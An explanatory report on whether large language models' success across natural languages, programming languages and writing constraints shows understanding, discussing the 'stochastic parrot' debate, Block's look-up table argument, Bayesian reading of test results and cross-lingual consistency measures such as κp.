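# Performance across languages and writing constraints as evidence of understanding in large language models

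## The tests and the two readings of them

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, including code. A user can give a model the same puzzle in English and then in Swahili, request the solution as a Python program, or forbid the past tense in the reply. A good model will often solve the puzzle in every case, but it may also succeed in English and fail in Swahili. Researchers treat both outcomes as evidence on the disputed question of whether a model works out what a problem requires or relies on the problem's resemblance to text in its training data.

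In this report, the *task* is what the solver must work out, whatever words or code express it. The *form* is the language, programming language or writing constraint used to pose the task or required in the model's answer.

### What a model learns from

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They split an enormous collection of documents into *tokens*, the units of text that the model takes in and produces. A token may be a common word, part of a rarer one, or a punctuation mark. At each position, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that did come next.

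What a person writes next depends on many things, including grammar, knowledge of the world, mood and whether the statement is true. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) observe in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* that prediction combines all of these into a single score. A plausible continuation therefore doesn't show which of them the model has learned.

In later stages, developers train the model further on human judgements of its answers, among other things, and this changes it a good deal. Without this training it makes a poor assistant, because the text after a question on the internet is usually not the answer, as The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) points out.

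Forms differ greatly in *familiarity*, meaning how much text in a given form the model is likely to have seen. English dominates the web. Swahili has tens of millions of speakers but a tiny share of the web's pages. Programmers have published vast amounts of Python, much of it next to English explanations of what each line does. Brainfuck is the least familiar of these. It is an esoteric language, meaning a working programming language that is strange by design and hardly used in practice. It has eight single-character commands, and `[->+<]` adds one number to another. Some Brainfuck programs have been published, but most are toy examples.

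Few developers publish their training data, so researchers usually have to estimate how familiar a model is with the test material. They can search the collections that are open. Zimmerman and colleagues wanted test material that no model had seen, so they searched eight large training collections for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one of the strings, in unrelated contexts.

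Familiarity also affects how text is split into tokens. Tokenizers, the programs that do the splitting, keep frequent strings whole and break up rare ones, so a Swahili verb may become three or four tokens where its English counterpart is one. Zimmerman and colleagues noticed that models did worst on roughly the writing tasks whose answers split into the most tokens. They call the comparison crude, and it rests on one sample answer per task. It also can't separate the effect of splitting from the effect of rarity, because rarer strings tend to be split more.

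### One task in four forms

Here is a small task:

> Ann left before Ben arrived, and Ben arrived before Carla called. Had Ann left when Carla called?

The answer is yes. To get it, the solver has to join two facts about what came before what into a third. The same task can take other forms:

- In Swahili: *Ann aliondoka kabla Ben hajafika, na Ben alifika kabla Carla hajapiga simu. Je, Ann alikuwa ameondoka Carla alipopiga simu?*
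- As a program, with the question "What does this print, if it prints anything?": `assert ann_left < ben_arrived < carla_called; print(ann_left < carla_called)`
- Under a ban on tense: Ann's departure before Ben's arrival, Ben's arrival before Carla's call. At the moment of the call, Ann already gone?

These versions don't correspond part by part. Swahili puts the verb after *kabla* ("before") in a "not yet" form, so the opening reads, word for word, "Ann left before Ben has not yet arrived", and a solver who only swapped words would be misled by the negation. The program contains only three numbers and a "less than" sign, with no people or departures. The `assert` stops the program if the stated order is false, so anything the program prints must be `True`. The tenseless version lacks "had left", the English verb form that places one past event before another, and uses "already" to partly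 convey that order.

If a model gets all four right, one reading is that it represents the task, meaning that something inside it stands for the order of the three events and it uses this to answer. The rival reading is *surface pattern reuse*, in which the model answers from regularities in wording or code seen in training, without representing what the task asks. The rival reading is easy to believe here because the names come in alphabetical order, the sentence mentions the events in the order they happened, and "yes" is a reasonable guess anyway. Changing each "before" to "after" makes the right answer no but leaves the sentence looking almost the same, so a model that relied on the sentence's general look would probably still answer yes.

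In *From Form(s) to Meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) raise the same worry about the standard benchmarks, that a high score might reflect a grasp of the problems or just skill at producing text that correlates with what someone who grasped them would say. To separate the two, they draw on the philosopher Gottlob Frege. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, and a person who knows this will give the same facts about the planet under either name. So the researchers asked a model a question, had it translate or paraphrase the question, asked again, and compared the two answers. Having the model do the rewording matters because the two versions should then mean the same thing by the model's own judgment.

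A model can be consistent but wrong, for example if it names Marrakesh instead of Rabat as Morocco's capital in both English and German. Ohmer and colleagues tested a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and found that it was often inconsistent even about simple facts. That model is now old, but the method can still be used to test newer ones.

Consistent success across languages would not by itself settle whether a model understands. A model trained on plenty of English and German text could have learned separate patterns for each language, could convert everything into English first, or could use one representation for both. These possibilities have very different implications for understanding, but each could produce the same correct answers.

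### The stochastic parrot

The usual slogan for the sceptical reading, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. "Stochastic" means random, but according to set probabilities.

Most of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* is about harm. It warns that text from the web carries the prejudices of the people who write most of it, that developers collect more than they can document, and that readers will take fluent machine text for the word of somebody accountable for it. Its argument about meaning explains that last mistake. Every language pairs signs, which linguists call "forms", with meanings. The training data contains only the forms, so the model has no access to the meanings. When its output seems coherent, the coherence comes from the reader, who can't help looking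 for an intention behind the words. The paper therefore defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, by probability and without reference to meaning. It also cites experiments in which researchers removed accidental cues from the test items, and takes the results as proof that the models had been using those cues instead of understanding the language.

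This is a sweeping claim about meaning but a much more modest one about what a model can learn from signs. The same paper calls it an interesting question what models such as GPT-3 learn about linguistic structure, and it doesn't say that what they learn must be shallow.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" spread further than the argument behind it. The American Dialect Society made it the AI-related word of the year for 2023, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted that he was a stochastic parrot too, and so was everybody else. In Bender, Costello and colleagues (2025), *Unsafe AI for Education*, an interview article, Bender explains that the purpose of the phrase was to make vivid that these systems handle only the sign side of language. She now thinks the verb "to parrot" is a better source for the metaphor than the bird. She also rejects the common objection that models produce new sentences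 while parrots repeat old ones, because "stochastic" was meant to indicate that the repetition is not verbatim. She complains that people invested in AI turned the phrase into a caricature and heard it as an insult. But in the same conversation she agrees that it means a model has no inner life, which is a different claim, so some of the drift in its meaning came from Bender herself.

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts at least seven claims that people make when they call a language model a "stochastic parrot". Among them are that models only follow word-to-word transition statistics, that they lack the inner operations that make up reasoning, that their competence will collapse on unfamiliar material, that they can't revise their beliefs, and that nobody can hold them to account for what they produce. The post argues that a critic who loses on one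 of these claims can move to another without admitting it, which seems right. It is less fair when it treats the 2021 definition of the term as a description of transition statistics, and a commenter under the post objects to this. The 2021 paper contrasts older models, which usually looked back five words or fewer, with newer ones that take in far longer stretches of text.

For tests across forms, the relevant version is what Zimmerman and colleagues call the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis. It holds that regularities among symbols, such as surface-level syntax and statistics about which tokens occur together, can ultimately explain everything a model does. They say they are testing what people often take "stochastic parrot" to imply, not the phrase as its inventors used it.

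A model could learn from text the general rule that if A is earlier than B and B is earlier than C, then A is earlier than C, and apply it in any language. The strong hypothesis would be false of that model. The 2021 argument would be unaffected, because the model would still have learned from signs alone and would still have no communicative intent. Bender and Koller made that case in 2020 with an imaginary octopus, a clever learner with access only to text. Tests that change the form of a task can therefore count heavily against the strong hypothesis but very little against the 2021 argument.

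In 2021 the phrase described models trained only to predict text, and The Argument holds that it is misleading to apply it to today's chatbots. Ohmer and colleagues note that even GPT-3.5 had learned from more than text alone, since human feedback on its answers arguably carries some information about what people intend. Sceptics can reply that ratings give a model little contact with meaning. Still, "the only input is text" no longer fully describes how developers train these systems.

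### Which patterns

Nobody in this dispute denies that models use patterns, so the useful question is which patterns they use. Zimmerman and colleagues, who argue against the view that models are parrots, concede that if a pattern can be arbitrarily abstract, then everything in their own paper is pattern matching.

In the example of Ann, Ben and Carla, a concrete pattern would be that a question of the form "Had … when … called?" tends to precede the word "yes". A more abstract one is a template with slots, in which "X before Y, and Y before Z" is followed by the answer that X comes first. This template still works when the names change, but it doesn't help with the Swahili version unless the model has a Swahili template too. A still more abstract pattern is the relation itself, that if one thing is earlier than a second and the second is earlier than a third, the first is earlier than the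 third, whether this is expressed by a conjunction, a "less than" sign or a string of nouns. A model could learn this pattern from prediction alone, because it helps to predict the next token in a great many documents. When the pattern is this abstract, "the model represents the task" and "the model uses a pattern" are no longer competing descriptions.

This range has no sharp dividing line. Surface pattern reuse is at the concrete end, and the disagreement is about how far from that end a model's behaviour lies.

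One experiment by Zimmerman and colleagues shows that a model's output can reflect both the instruction in a prompt and a simpler tendency to repeat what the prompt contains. They gave models a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. One prompt asked for an ordinary English story in spite of the list. Another presented the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. The tendency to repeat would, by itself, produce about the same number of rare pairs in both stories. With GPT-4o, rare pairs made up 0.2 per cent of all letter pairs in the median English story and 57 per cent in the median story in the new language, so the instruction had a large effect. But the presence of the list raised the count somewhat in every model, and for Llama, which had been trained only to predict text, the two prompts gave results too close to tell apart reliably.

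### General in what sense

People who credit a model with "general" understanding may mean that it can do one task in many forms, or that it can do many different tasks. A railway ticket machine with menus in twelve languages is general across forms, but it can only sell tickets. A woman who speaks only Swahili can't answer the English question about Ann, but she may be able to run a business, settle a family quarrel and repair a bicycle. Most tests that vary the language or add a writing constraint hold the task fixed, so they directly measure generality across forms. A model could solve one set of logic puzzles in fifty languages and fail at everything else.

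The boundary is not always clear. "Ann is taller than Ben, and Ben is taller than Carla" sounds like a new task, but written in Python it is the old program with different variable names and the comparison sign reversed. Whether a model that handles both has mastered two tasks or one depends on how abstractly we describe what it had to work out.

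## The argument from varied performance, premise by premise

People who treat success across forms as a sign of understanding seldom write the argument out. In full it runs roughly as follows:

1. The task stays the same while its form changes.
2. A system that only reused surface patterns would fail when the form changed, or its answers would drift.
3. The model succeeds across forms.
4. So the model represents the task apart from its form.

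Part of the argument's appeal is that people reason this way about each other. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Separating form and meaning*, use the example of a colleague who is fluent in French and English. Anyone who asks her whether a statement is true expects the same answer in both languages. But a language model, unlike the colleague, may well have processed millions of French documents that might contain the answer.

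The argument also has a gap just before its conclusion. If premises 2 and 3 are true, the model does more than reuse surface patterns. Step 4 is a claim about what else the model does, but the premises are also compatible with other answers.

### Does the task stay the same?

Moving the puzzle about Ann, Ben and Carla from English to Swahili barely changes the work needed to solve it, but moving it to Brainfuck adds a lot. A Brainfuck program works on a tape, a row of memory cells that each hold a number. Its commands can only move one cell left or right, raise or lower the current number by one, repeat a stretch of code until a cell reaches zero, and read or print a character. The language has no "less than" operator, so to find out whether 2 comes before 5, the program has to lower both numbers together, one step at a time, and check which reaches zero first. To print "True", it has to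 bring a cell up to 84, the code number for the letter T, and then produce the other three letters the same way. A model that fails at this may have worked out the order of events correctly but lost count on the tape.

Writing bans can also add a second task. To tell a story without the letter "e", a model has to attend to spelling, which is difficult because it takes in tokens, not letters. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) give this as the reason models notoriously miscount the r's in "strawberry". The word may reach the model as "str", "aw" and "berry", so they compare the mistake to a limit of perception more than of thought.

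Researchers sometimes disagree about whether a change to a test leaves the task the same. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a dispute about letter puzzles, such as working out that if ABC becomes ABE, MNO becomes MNQ. Webb and colleagues had found in 2023 that models could match or beat the average person at such puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, so that the solver had to use an unfamiliar order of letters. The models' scores fell, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the gap, because people also have to keep track of positions but can look back at the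 alphabet on the page. This reply can be tested. If counting is the only problem, a model that can run code to count should score well again.

This extra work means we can conclude less from a failure, while a success is, if anything, more impressive. Other forms reduce the work, which makes a success less impressive. For example, a model that only has to write the puzzle as a Python program can copy the two facts and the question into code and leave the computer to find the answer.

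### Three ways to succeed

Premise 2 is true of a system whose patterns all come from one language. Real models have seen many languages, and at least three hypotheses could explain why a model solves the puzzle in both English and French. The *separate skills* hypothesis is that the model learned the task separately in each form. The *pivot* hypothesis is that it converts the task into one familiar form, such as English or Python, and works there. The *shared task representation* hypothesis is that it uses the same internal state, tied to no single form, for the task in all of them. Only a shared task representation would make step 4 true as it stands.

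These hypotheses concern where the processing happens and don't settle how good it is. A model with separate skills might have a sound grasp of "before" and "after" in English and another, equally sound, in French. A model with a pivot might translate the Swahili into English and then apply only a template, "X before Y, and Y before Z". Surface pattern reuse would then survive the change of form, contrary to premise 2, because the translation undoes the change before the model applies the template.

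French is a familiar form, so success there fits all three hypotheses. A language the model has hardly seen is a better test. If the model has separate skills for each language, it should do badly, since it has had no chance to learn the task in this one. If it pivots through English, its performance should depend on how well it can translate. It should have little trouble if it can use a short grammar to translate into English, and it should fail even easy tasks if it can't. If it has a shared task representation, it doesn't need an English version, but it can still fail because it has to read the question and write the answer in the unfamiliar language.

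Errors can also help distinguish these explanations. If the skills are separate, a model's mistakes in English should not predict its mistakes in Swahili well, except on questions that are hard in any language and falsehoods that people repeat in both. If the model pivots through English, mistakes made in English should appear in every language, along with others from the conversion. For example, English uses "you" for one person or several, but Swahili distinguishes them, so the model might lose track of how many people a Swahili speaker was addressing. A shared task representation would also cause mistakes to recur across languages, but without this bias towards English.

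These explanations should differ most clearly in the model's internal states. If the model has separate skills for each language, its states should differ between the English and Swahili puzzles even when it answers both correctly. If it uses English as a pivot, its states midway through a Swahili question should resemble those for the English translation, and damaging its English should also harm its Swahili. If it uses a shared task representation, the same state should work for both puzzles, so copying that state from the Swahili run into an English one (activation patching) should transfer the order of events. But the copying might also work with a pivot, once the model has converted the Swahili into English, and a shared state might look English if the model was trained mostly on English.

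A model may also do several of these things at once. Millière and Rathkopf cite work on small networks in which a general method for a task can run alongside a cruder one and interfere with it.

Tasks in which familiar patterns lead to the wrong answer can strengthen premise 2, because a system that relied only on those patterns should fail. Zimmerman and colleagues built such tasks from rules for fictional languages. One rule requires a second verb, unrelated to the first and marked with a rare ending, and hardly anything in ordinary text favours such a sentence. They describe the result as an existence proof that some models, under some conditions, follow an instruction's content even when surface regularities favour a different output. The experiment doesn't show what the models use to do this. The languages were described in English, so the models could still have used English as a pivot.

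### Block's look-up table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block gave a reason to think that even a model's passing every test in every form would not be enough to show that it understands.

Block started from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and has to tell whether it is a person or a machine. If the test lasts an hour, the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite, because only so much can be typed in that time. A large and clever team with plenty of time and money could in principle list every conversation in which the partner's replies make sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A very simple machine could then use the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that open with it, picks one at random and types out the second sentence.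 After the judge replies, it looks for conversations that open with those three sentences, and so on. The machine would chat as sensibly as Aunt Bertha for the full hour, but in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and any wit it showed would be the programmers'.

If the team added conversations in French and Brainfuck, the machine would also be perfectly consistent across forms. It would satisfy premise 3 as well as any system could, but step 4 would still be false of it.

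Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, a view he called psychologism. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that many philosophy classes on artificial intelligence now begin from it. Block allowed that the processing could differ from a human being's. He imagined Martians who differ from people in the way that two designs for a reasoning machine might differ. One design applies its rules directly to English sentences, and the other first translates the sentences into an artificial language that displays their logical form. He thought it chauvinism to deny the Martians intelligence because of such a difference. The two designs are close to a pivot and a shared task representation, so on Block's view, doing all its work in English would not by itself make a model unintelligent.

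The obvious reply is that the table would be too large to build. Block himself took an estimate of 10^30 grammatical twenty-word English sentences and supposed, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation needs perhaps a hundred such sentences, which gives 10^1500 strings, more than there are particles in the universe. Changes of form would make the table larger still. If each of the hundred sentences could be in either of two languages, the count would grow by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

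Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a memorising machine could last within the limits of physics. Speech at 200 words a minute carries about 17 bits of information a second, so the number of conversations to store doubles about 17 times a second. Even if the memory filled the universe and held one bit in every Planck volume, which is a far too generous assumption, it would run out after about 37 seconds. A universe ten times as wide would add roughly 0.6 of a second. Allowing for the time signals take to cross so large a store cuts the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density would last less than six seconds. Shieber concludes that the memorising machine is no objection to treating a pass in the Turing test as sufficient grounds for attributing intelligence.

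Block had already answered that the machine only needs to be logically possible. He was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. Shieber's argument matters more for judging an actual language model. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the sceptical view that these models are real-world approximations to Block's machine, more flexible than a fixed table but still dependent on shallow correlations. Size does rule out the fixed table for open-ended conversation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 can't supply 13 × 12.

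The reply from size doesn't rule out an approximation to the table. Block suggested a hybrid that combines a modest store of conversations with tricks like those of an early program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. Any model has to compress what it learned into a limited space, and it could do so with tricks, templates or general rules. The reply is also weakest for fixed tests with short answers, where researchers most often want to use it. A table covering a few hundred questions with one-word answers, in fifty languages, would fit easily on a phone.

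### What an average hides

Evidence for premise 3 usually comes as a score. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right in English and 80 of the same 100 right in Swahili. The equal scores don't establish that one ability is at work in both languages, because the number of questions the model got right in both could be anything from 60 to 80. If success in one language were unrelated to success in the other, the expected number would be 64. The claim that the model "succeeds across forms" could therefore fail for up to 40 of the 100 questions without any difference in the averages, so testing it requires comparing the results question by question. Even a large overlap could come from two separate skills, because easy questions are easy in both languages.

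### What one success is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a success should change someone's confidence in each of the three hypotheses. A hypothesis's updated probability is its prior probability times the probability of the observed result if that hypothesis is true, divided by the sum of these products for all three hypotheses so that the updated probabilities add up to one. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. Each column of updated probabilities starts from a prior of one third for each hypothesis.

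| Hypothesis | Chance of success in French | Probability after that success | Chance of success in an invented language | Probability after that success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate skills | 0.90 | 32.7% | 0.05 | 4% |
| Pivot | 0.90 | 32.7% | 0.50 | 40% |
| Shared task representation | 0.95 | 34.5% | 0.70 | 56% |

The French result changes almost nothing, because it was very likely under all three hypotheses. Success in the invented language lowers the probability of separate skills to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50 + 0.70), or 4 per cent. It does much less to distinguish the other two hypotheses. The odds of a shared task representation against a pivot go from even to 1.4 to 1, which is too close to even to justify confidence in either.

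A reader may object to the equal priors. But if someone began 90 per cent confident in separate skills and gave each rival 5 per cent, the invented-language test alone would still lower their confidence in separate skills to 43 per cent.

The 0.05 is more open to dispute, because it rests on the assumption that nothing the model learned in familiar languages would help. If the invented language is only English with the words swapped, a sceptic could fairly raise the figure to 0.50, and the probability of separate skills would then end up at 29 per cent. Grzankowski and colleagues raise the same problem about tests in general. Changing the characters' names in a familiar puzzle leaves it so close to the training data that success might still come from prior exposure, but nobody has a principled account of how different a new version must be. They think that people who argue from failures to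 generalise ought to have such an account, but people who argue from successes need one just as much.

### What a failure is worth

Sceptics often run the argument in reverse, using what Grzankowski and colleagues call the robustness strategy. They reason that a model with some capability should perform robustly on every type of task for which that capability is enough. If it fails on one, observers should lower their confidence that it has the capability, because the capability no longer best explains its successes elsewhere. Grzankowski and colleagues illustrate this with a student who does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor would start to wonder whether she had memorised questions that he kept reusing.

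Failure in the invented language would make a shared task representation less likely without ruling it out. With the same made-up numbers and equal priors, its probability would fall from 33 per cent to 17, while that of separate skills would rise to 54. The fall is no steeper because the numbers include a 30 per cent chance of failure even if the model has a shared representation, which covers anything that could prevent it from showing an ability it has.

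Linguists distinguish competence from performance. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains that Noam Chomsky, in 1965, used *competence* to mean a speaker's idealised knowledge of a language's grammar and *performance* to mean what the speaker does with that knowledge in practice, with limited memory, distractions and slips of the tongue. Millière and Rathkopf adapt the terms so that they don't presuppose human knowledge. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can therefore perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite competence because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models nearly always use the distinction to discount successes and hardly ever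 to excuse failures.

In one of their examples of excusable failure, Hu and Frank asked models which sentence was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", with 1 or 2 as the answer. They also compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences, and this often gave better results. A model could therefore give the grammatical sentence a higher probability and still choose the wrong one when asked. In another example, an experimental model had to say what was too big in a sentence about fitting glow sticks into jars. It favoured "jars" at first, but switched to "glow sticks" when it could run its internal loop more times before answering.

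*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes how small networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, first memorise sums, then learn a general method, and only afterwards clear out the memorised answers. Millière and Rathkopf add that until the networks finish doing so, the memorised answers can interfere with their answers to new sums, even though they have already learned the general method. A test at that stage would therefore underestimate what the networks have learned.

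Some researchers reject this defence. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes Katzir's view that when these models fail, "it is their competence that is at fault". This view has some merit, since a program doesn't get tired or nervous. But the glow stick and clock arithmetic examples show that a program can face different obstacles.

The main danger is that "it has the competence" could be used to excuse any failure. Block imagined a critic who objects that people, unlike the table, could converse for ever if they had unlimited memory and never got bored. He agreed, but pointed out that the critic was now talking about language mechanisms, memory and motivation as separate parts inside a person, and no longer about behaviour. Similarly, blaming a model's failure in Brainfuck on the tape is a claim about what happens inside the model.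 It needs support, either from examining the model's internals or from a test that removes the supposed obstacle. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general rule that one failed test does not prove a capacity absent. A failure that persists after the obstacles are removed is much harder to dismiss.

Ohmer and colleagues tried to produce failures of that kind in 2023 by having a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 translate a question and answer it again. When asked whether two sentences meant the same, or whether one followed from the other, the model gave matching answers in only 63 to 86 per cent of cases, depending on the task and the languages. The researchers checked that the translations were good and that the model could do the tasks reasonably well in English, so bad translation or a general inability to do the tasks is unlikely to explain the disagreement. When they translated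 only the instruction "Do the following sentences have the same meaning?" into German and left the sentences in English, 7 per cent of the answers changed. Some of those changes may be chance, since the settings left a little randomness in the model's replies. But the model had just written the one-line German question itself, so it is hard to see how the translation could have made the task harder.

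The kind of mistake matters too. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who is to operate on his injured son says "that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report that models still gave this answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died, or so that the surgeon was explicitly a man. Reusing a surface pattern would produce this error. Grzankowski and colleagues compare it with a human slip. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that it was Noah. The comparison is fair up to a point, and it suggests a further test. People who know the story correct themselves when told to look at the name again. If a model still answered that the surgeon was the dead mother after a similar hint, the case that it understands would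 be weaker. Grzankowski and colleagues, who are defending the models, accept that a catastrophic enough pattern of errors would be strong evidence against a capacity.

If a model solves the puzzle in English but fails it in Swahili, and other explanations for the failure have been ruled out, the failure is evidence against step 4, the claim that the model represents the task independently of its form. The model may still represent the order of events when the question is in English.

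## The same question in different natural languages

If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right in English and 80 in Swahili, and the two sets of answers are unrelated, it should get about 64 right in both languages. That baseline is slightly low, because some questions are easier than others in any language. Suppose the model has a 95 per cent chance of getting each of 50 easy questions right in either language, and a 65 per cent chance with each of 50 hard ones. It still averages 80 in each language. But even if its English and Swahili answers are unrelated within each half, it should get about 45 easy questions (0.95 × 0.95 × 50) and 21 hard ones (0.65 × 0.65 × 50) right in both. Shared difficulty alone could therefore produce an overlap of about 66.

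### Measures of agreement

Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, define several measures for multiple-choice tests. One is the share of questions a model gets right in one language that it also gets right in another. This share can depend on the direction of comparison. If a model gets 90 questions right in English and 60 in Swahili, and all 60 are among the 90, then two thirds of its right answers in English carry over to Swahili, but all of its right answers in Swahili carry over to English. Lim and colleagues also measure the share of wrong answers in one language for which the model picks the same wrong option in the other.

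Their third measure ranks the options by the probability the model gives each one. They compare the rankings in two languages with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. This picks up agreement below the top choice, but it may not show whether the answer a user sees has changed. For example, if a model ranks the options for a question A, B, C, D in English, the Swahili rankings B, A, C, D and A, B, D, C would both give a correlation of 0.8, but only the first changes the answer.

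Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *What if I ask in alia lingua?*, use a measure called κp, which corrects for chance:

κp = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If a model's accuracy is a₁ in one language and a₂ in the other, and each question has C options, the expected agreement is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(C − 1). The first term is the chance that both answers are right, and the second is the chance that both are the same wrong option. The full version of κp uses the probabilities of all the options, but this table uses only the chosen answers to make the idea easier to see. It assumes 100 questions with four options each and 80 right answers in each language. The last column is an invented result, and the two before it assume that wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options.

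| | Unrelated answers | Only difficulty shared | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both languages | 64 | 66 | 70 |
| Same wrong option in both | 1.3 | 2.1 | 8 |
| Right English answers that carry over | 80% | 83% | 87.5% |
| Wrong English answers that carry over | 7% | 10% | 40% |
| κp | 0 | 0.09 | 0.37 |

In the invented result, the right answers overlap on only four more questions than shared difficulty predicts, but the model repeats its mistakes about four times as often as predicted. Right answers have a common cause outside the model, their truth, so English and Swahili texts can each teach them separately. The same mistake is much less likely to appear in both sets of texts, which is why shared mistakes are informative.

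There are exceptions. Some wrong options tempt people in every language, and a model that doesn't know the answer may choose option A whatever the language. κp doesn't correct for either of these effects, or for shared difficulty, because it calculates expected agreement from the average accuracies alone.

A model can also give different answers to the same question in the same language, because most models generate text partly at random. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) reports that when small open models were sampled 32 times per question in each language, their answers agreed more within a language than across languages. Disagreement between a model's English and Swahili answers is therefore evidence about language only to the extent that it exceeds the disagreement among repeated answers in English.

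### GPT-3.5 in five languages

Ohmer and colleagues included this baseline in their 2024 experiments on GPT-3.5, which ruled out rival explanations more carefully than most later studies. The experiments used English, German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish, whose shares of a large web collection ranged from 46 per cent for English to 0.7 per cent for Swedish.

Some of their questions asked for simple facts, such as who won a given medal in women's downhill skiing at the Olympics. When they asked the model the same English question twice, its answers matched 88.9 per cent of the time. When they replaced the second question with the model's own English paraphrase, the match rate fell to 61.5 per cent. Asked for the 1988 bronze medallist, the model named Brigitte Oertli for the original wording and Karin Dedler for the paraphrase. It got fewer than 38 per cent of these skiing questions right, so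 it was often guessing, but its guesses were fairly stable when the wording stayed the same.

The researchers also calculated the highest consistency the model could have reached, given its accuracy in each language. If it gets 80 per cent of questions right in one language and 60 per cent in another, at least 20 per cent of its answers must differ, so consistency can't exceed 80 per cent. Accuracy on most of the fact questions was similar in all five languages, so the maximum was high, but the model's actual consistency was well below it.

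Mistranslation does not seem to explain most of the model's inconsistency across languages. Native speakers judged the translated instructions largely correct, and restricting the comparison to the best translations of the test material changed consistency by less than three percentage points in either direction. The researchers then replaced the model's translations with external reference translations. This should have raised consistency if poor translation was the problem, but consistency fell in six of seven cases. Translation mattered somewhat for sums written out in words, since the model got both numbers right in only 81 per cent of its Swedish versions, but the inconsistencies were more frequent than the translation errors.

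After largely ruling out translation as the explanation, Ohmer and colleagues asked whether the model misunderstood the instruction or understood it but did the task badly. One task was to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With the instruction in German and the sentences in English, only 57.9 per cent of the answers matched those to the all-English version, compared with 88.5 per cent when the instruction was in English and the sentences were in German. The model could handle German sentences, but the German instruction changed how it did the task. Reading comprehension showed the reverse pattern, with 94.1 per cent of answers matching when only the instruction was in German and 84.7 per cent when only the material was. The sentence task may have been a particular weakness of this model, because an older version of GPT-3.5 had been much more accurate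 on it.

Two further results favour separate skills for at least part of what the model knew. Its answers were more consistent when its English answer was right than when it was wrong, and this gap was larger across languages than across two runs in English. It also tended to know facts about a country better in that country's language. When asked in Dutch for the birth years of Dutch writers, it was almost four points more accurate than its average for those writers across the five languages. Italian writers were the only exception among the groups tested.

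### Does consistency grow with capability?

Mishra and colleagues tested eight open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions covering 47 subjects in 20 languages. The larger and more accurate a model was, the higher its κp across languages. Each model also tended to agree more with itself across languages than with the other seven models in the same language.

That comparison with other models counts against the view that a model has a separate skill for each language. Different developers train on much the same Swahili web pages, so if a model's Swahili answers came mainly from Swahili text, different models should often make the same mistakes in Swahili. Yet they agreed with each other less than each agreed with itself across languages. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because it pairs models of very different ability, which lowers their agreement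 with each other, and because a model's habits, such as a tendency to choose option A, carry over between languages, which raises its agreement with itself.

κp also penalises hesitation. A model that gave the right option 70 per cent and each of three others 10 per cent, on every question in both languages, would score exactly zero, although its preferences never changed. If larger models are more decisive, this could account for some of the rise with size. But Mishra and colleagues report the same pattern with older measures of agreement that look only at the chosen option, so it is unlikely to account for all of it.

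They found more consistency in science and mathematics than in the humanities and social sciences, and suggest that culture affects the latter more. The difference may also be partly because the options in a mathematics question are often numbers or formulas, which look the same in most languages.

Other results show less benefit from size. Lim and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but improved little in consistency relative to their size. In *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model scored 73.8 for consistency between English and Spanish on common-sense questions and 39.5 between English and Swahili. A version half the size scored 77.8 and 35.6, so familiarity with the language made much more difference than doubling the size.

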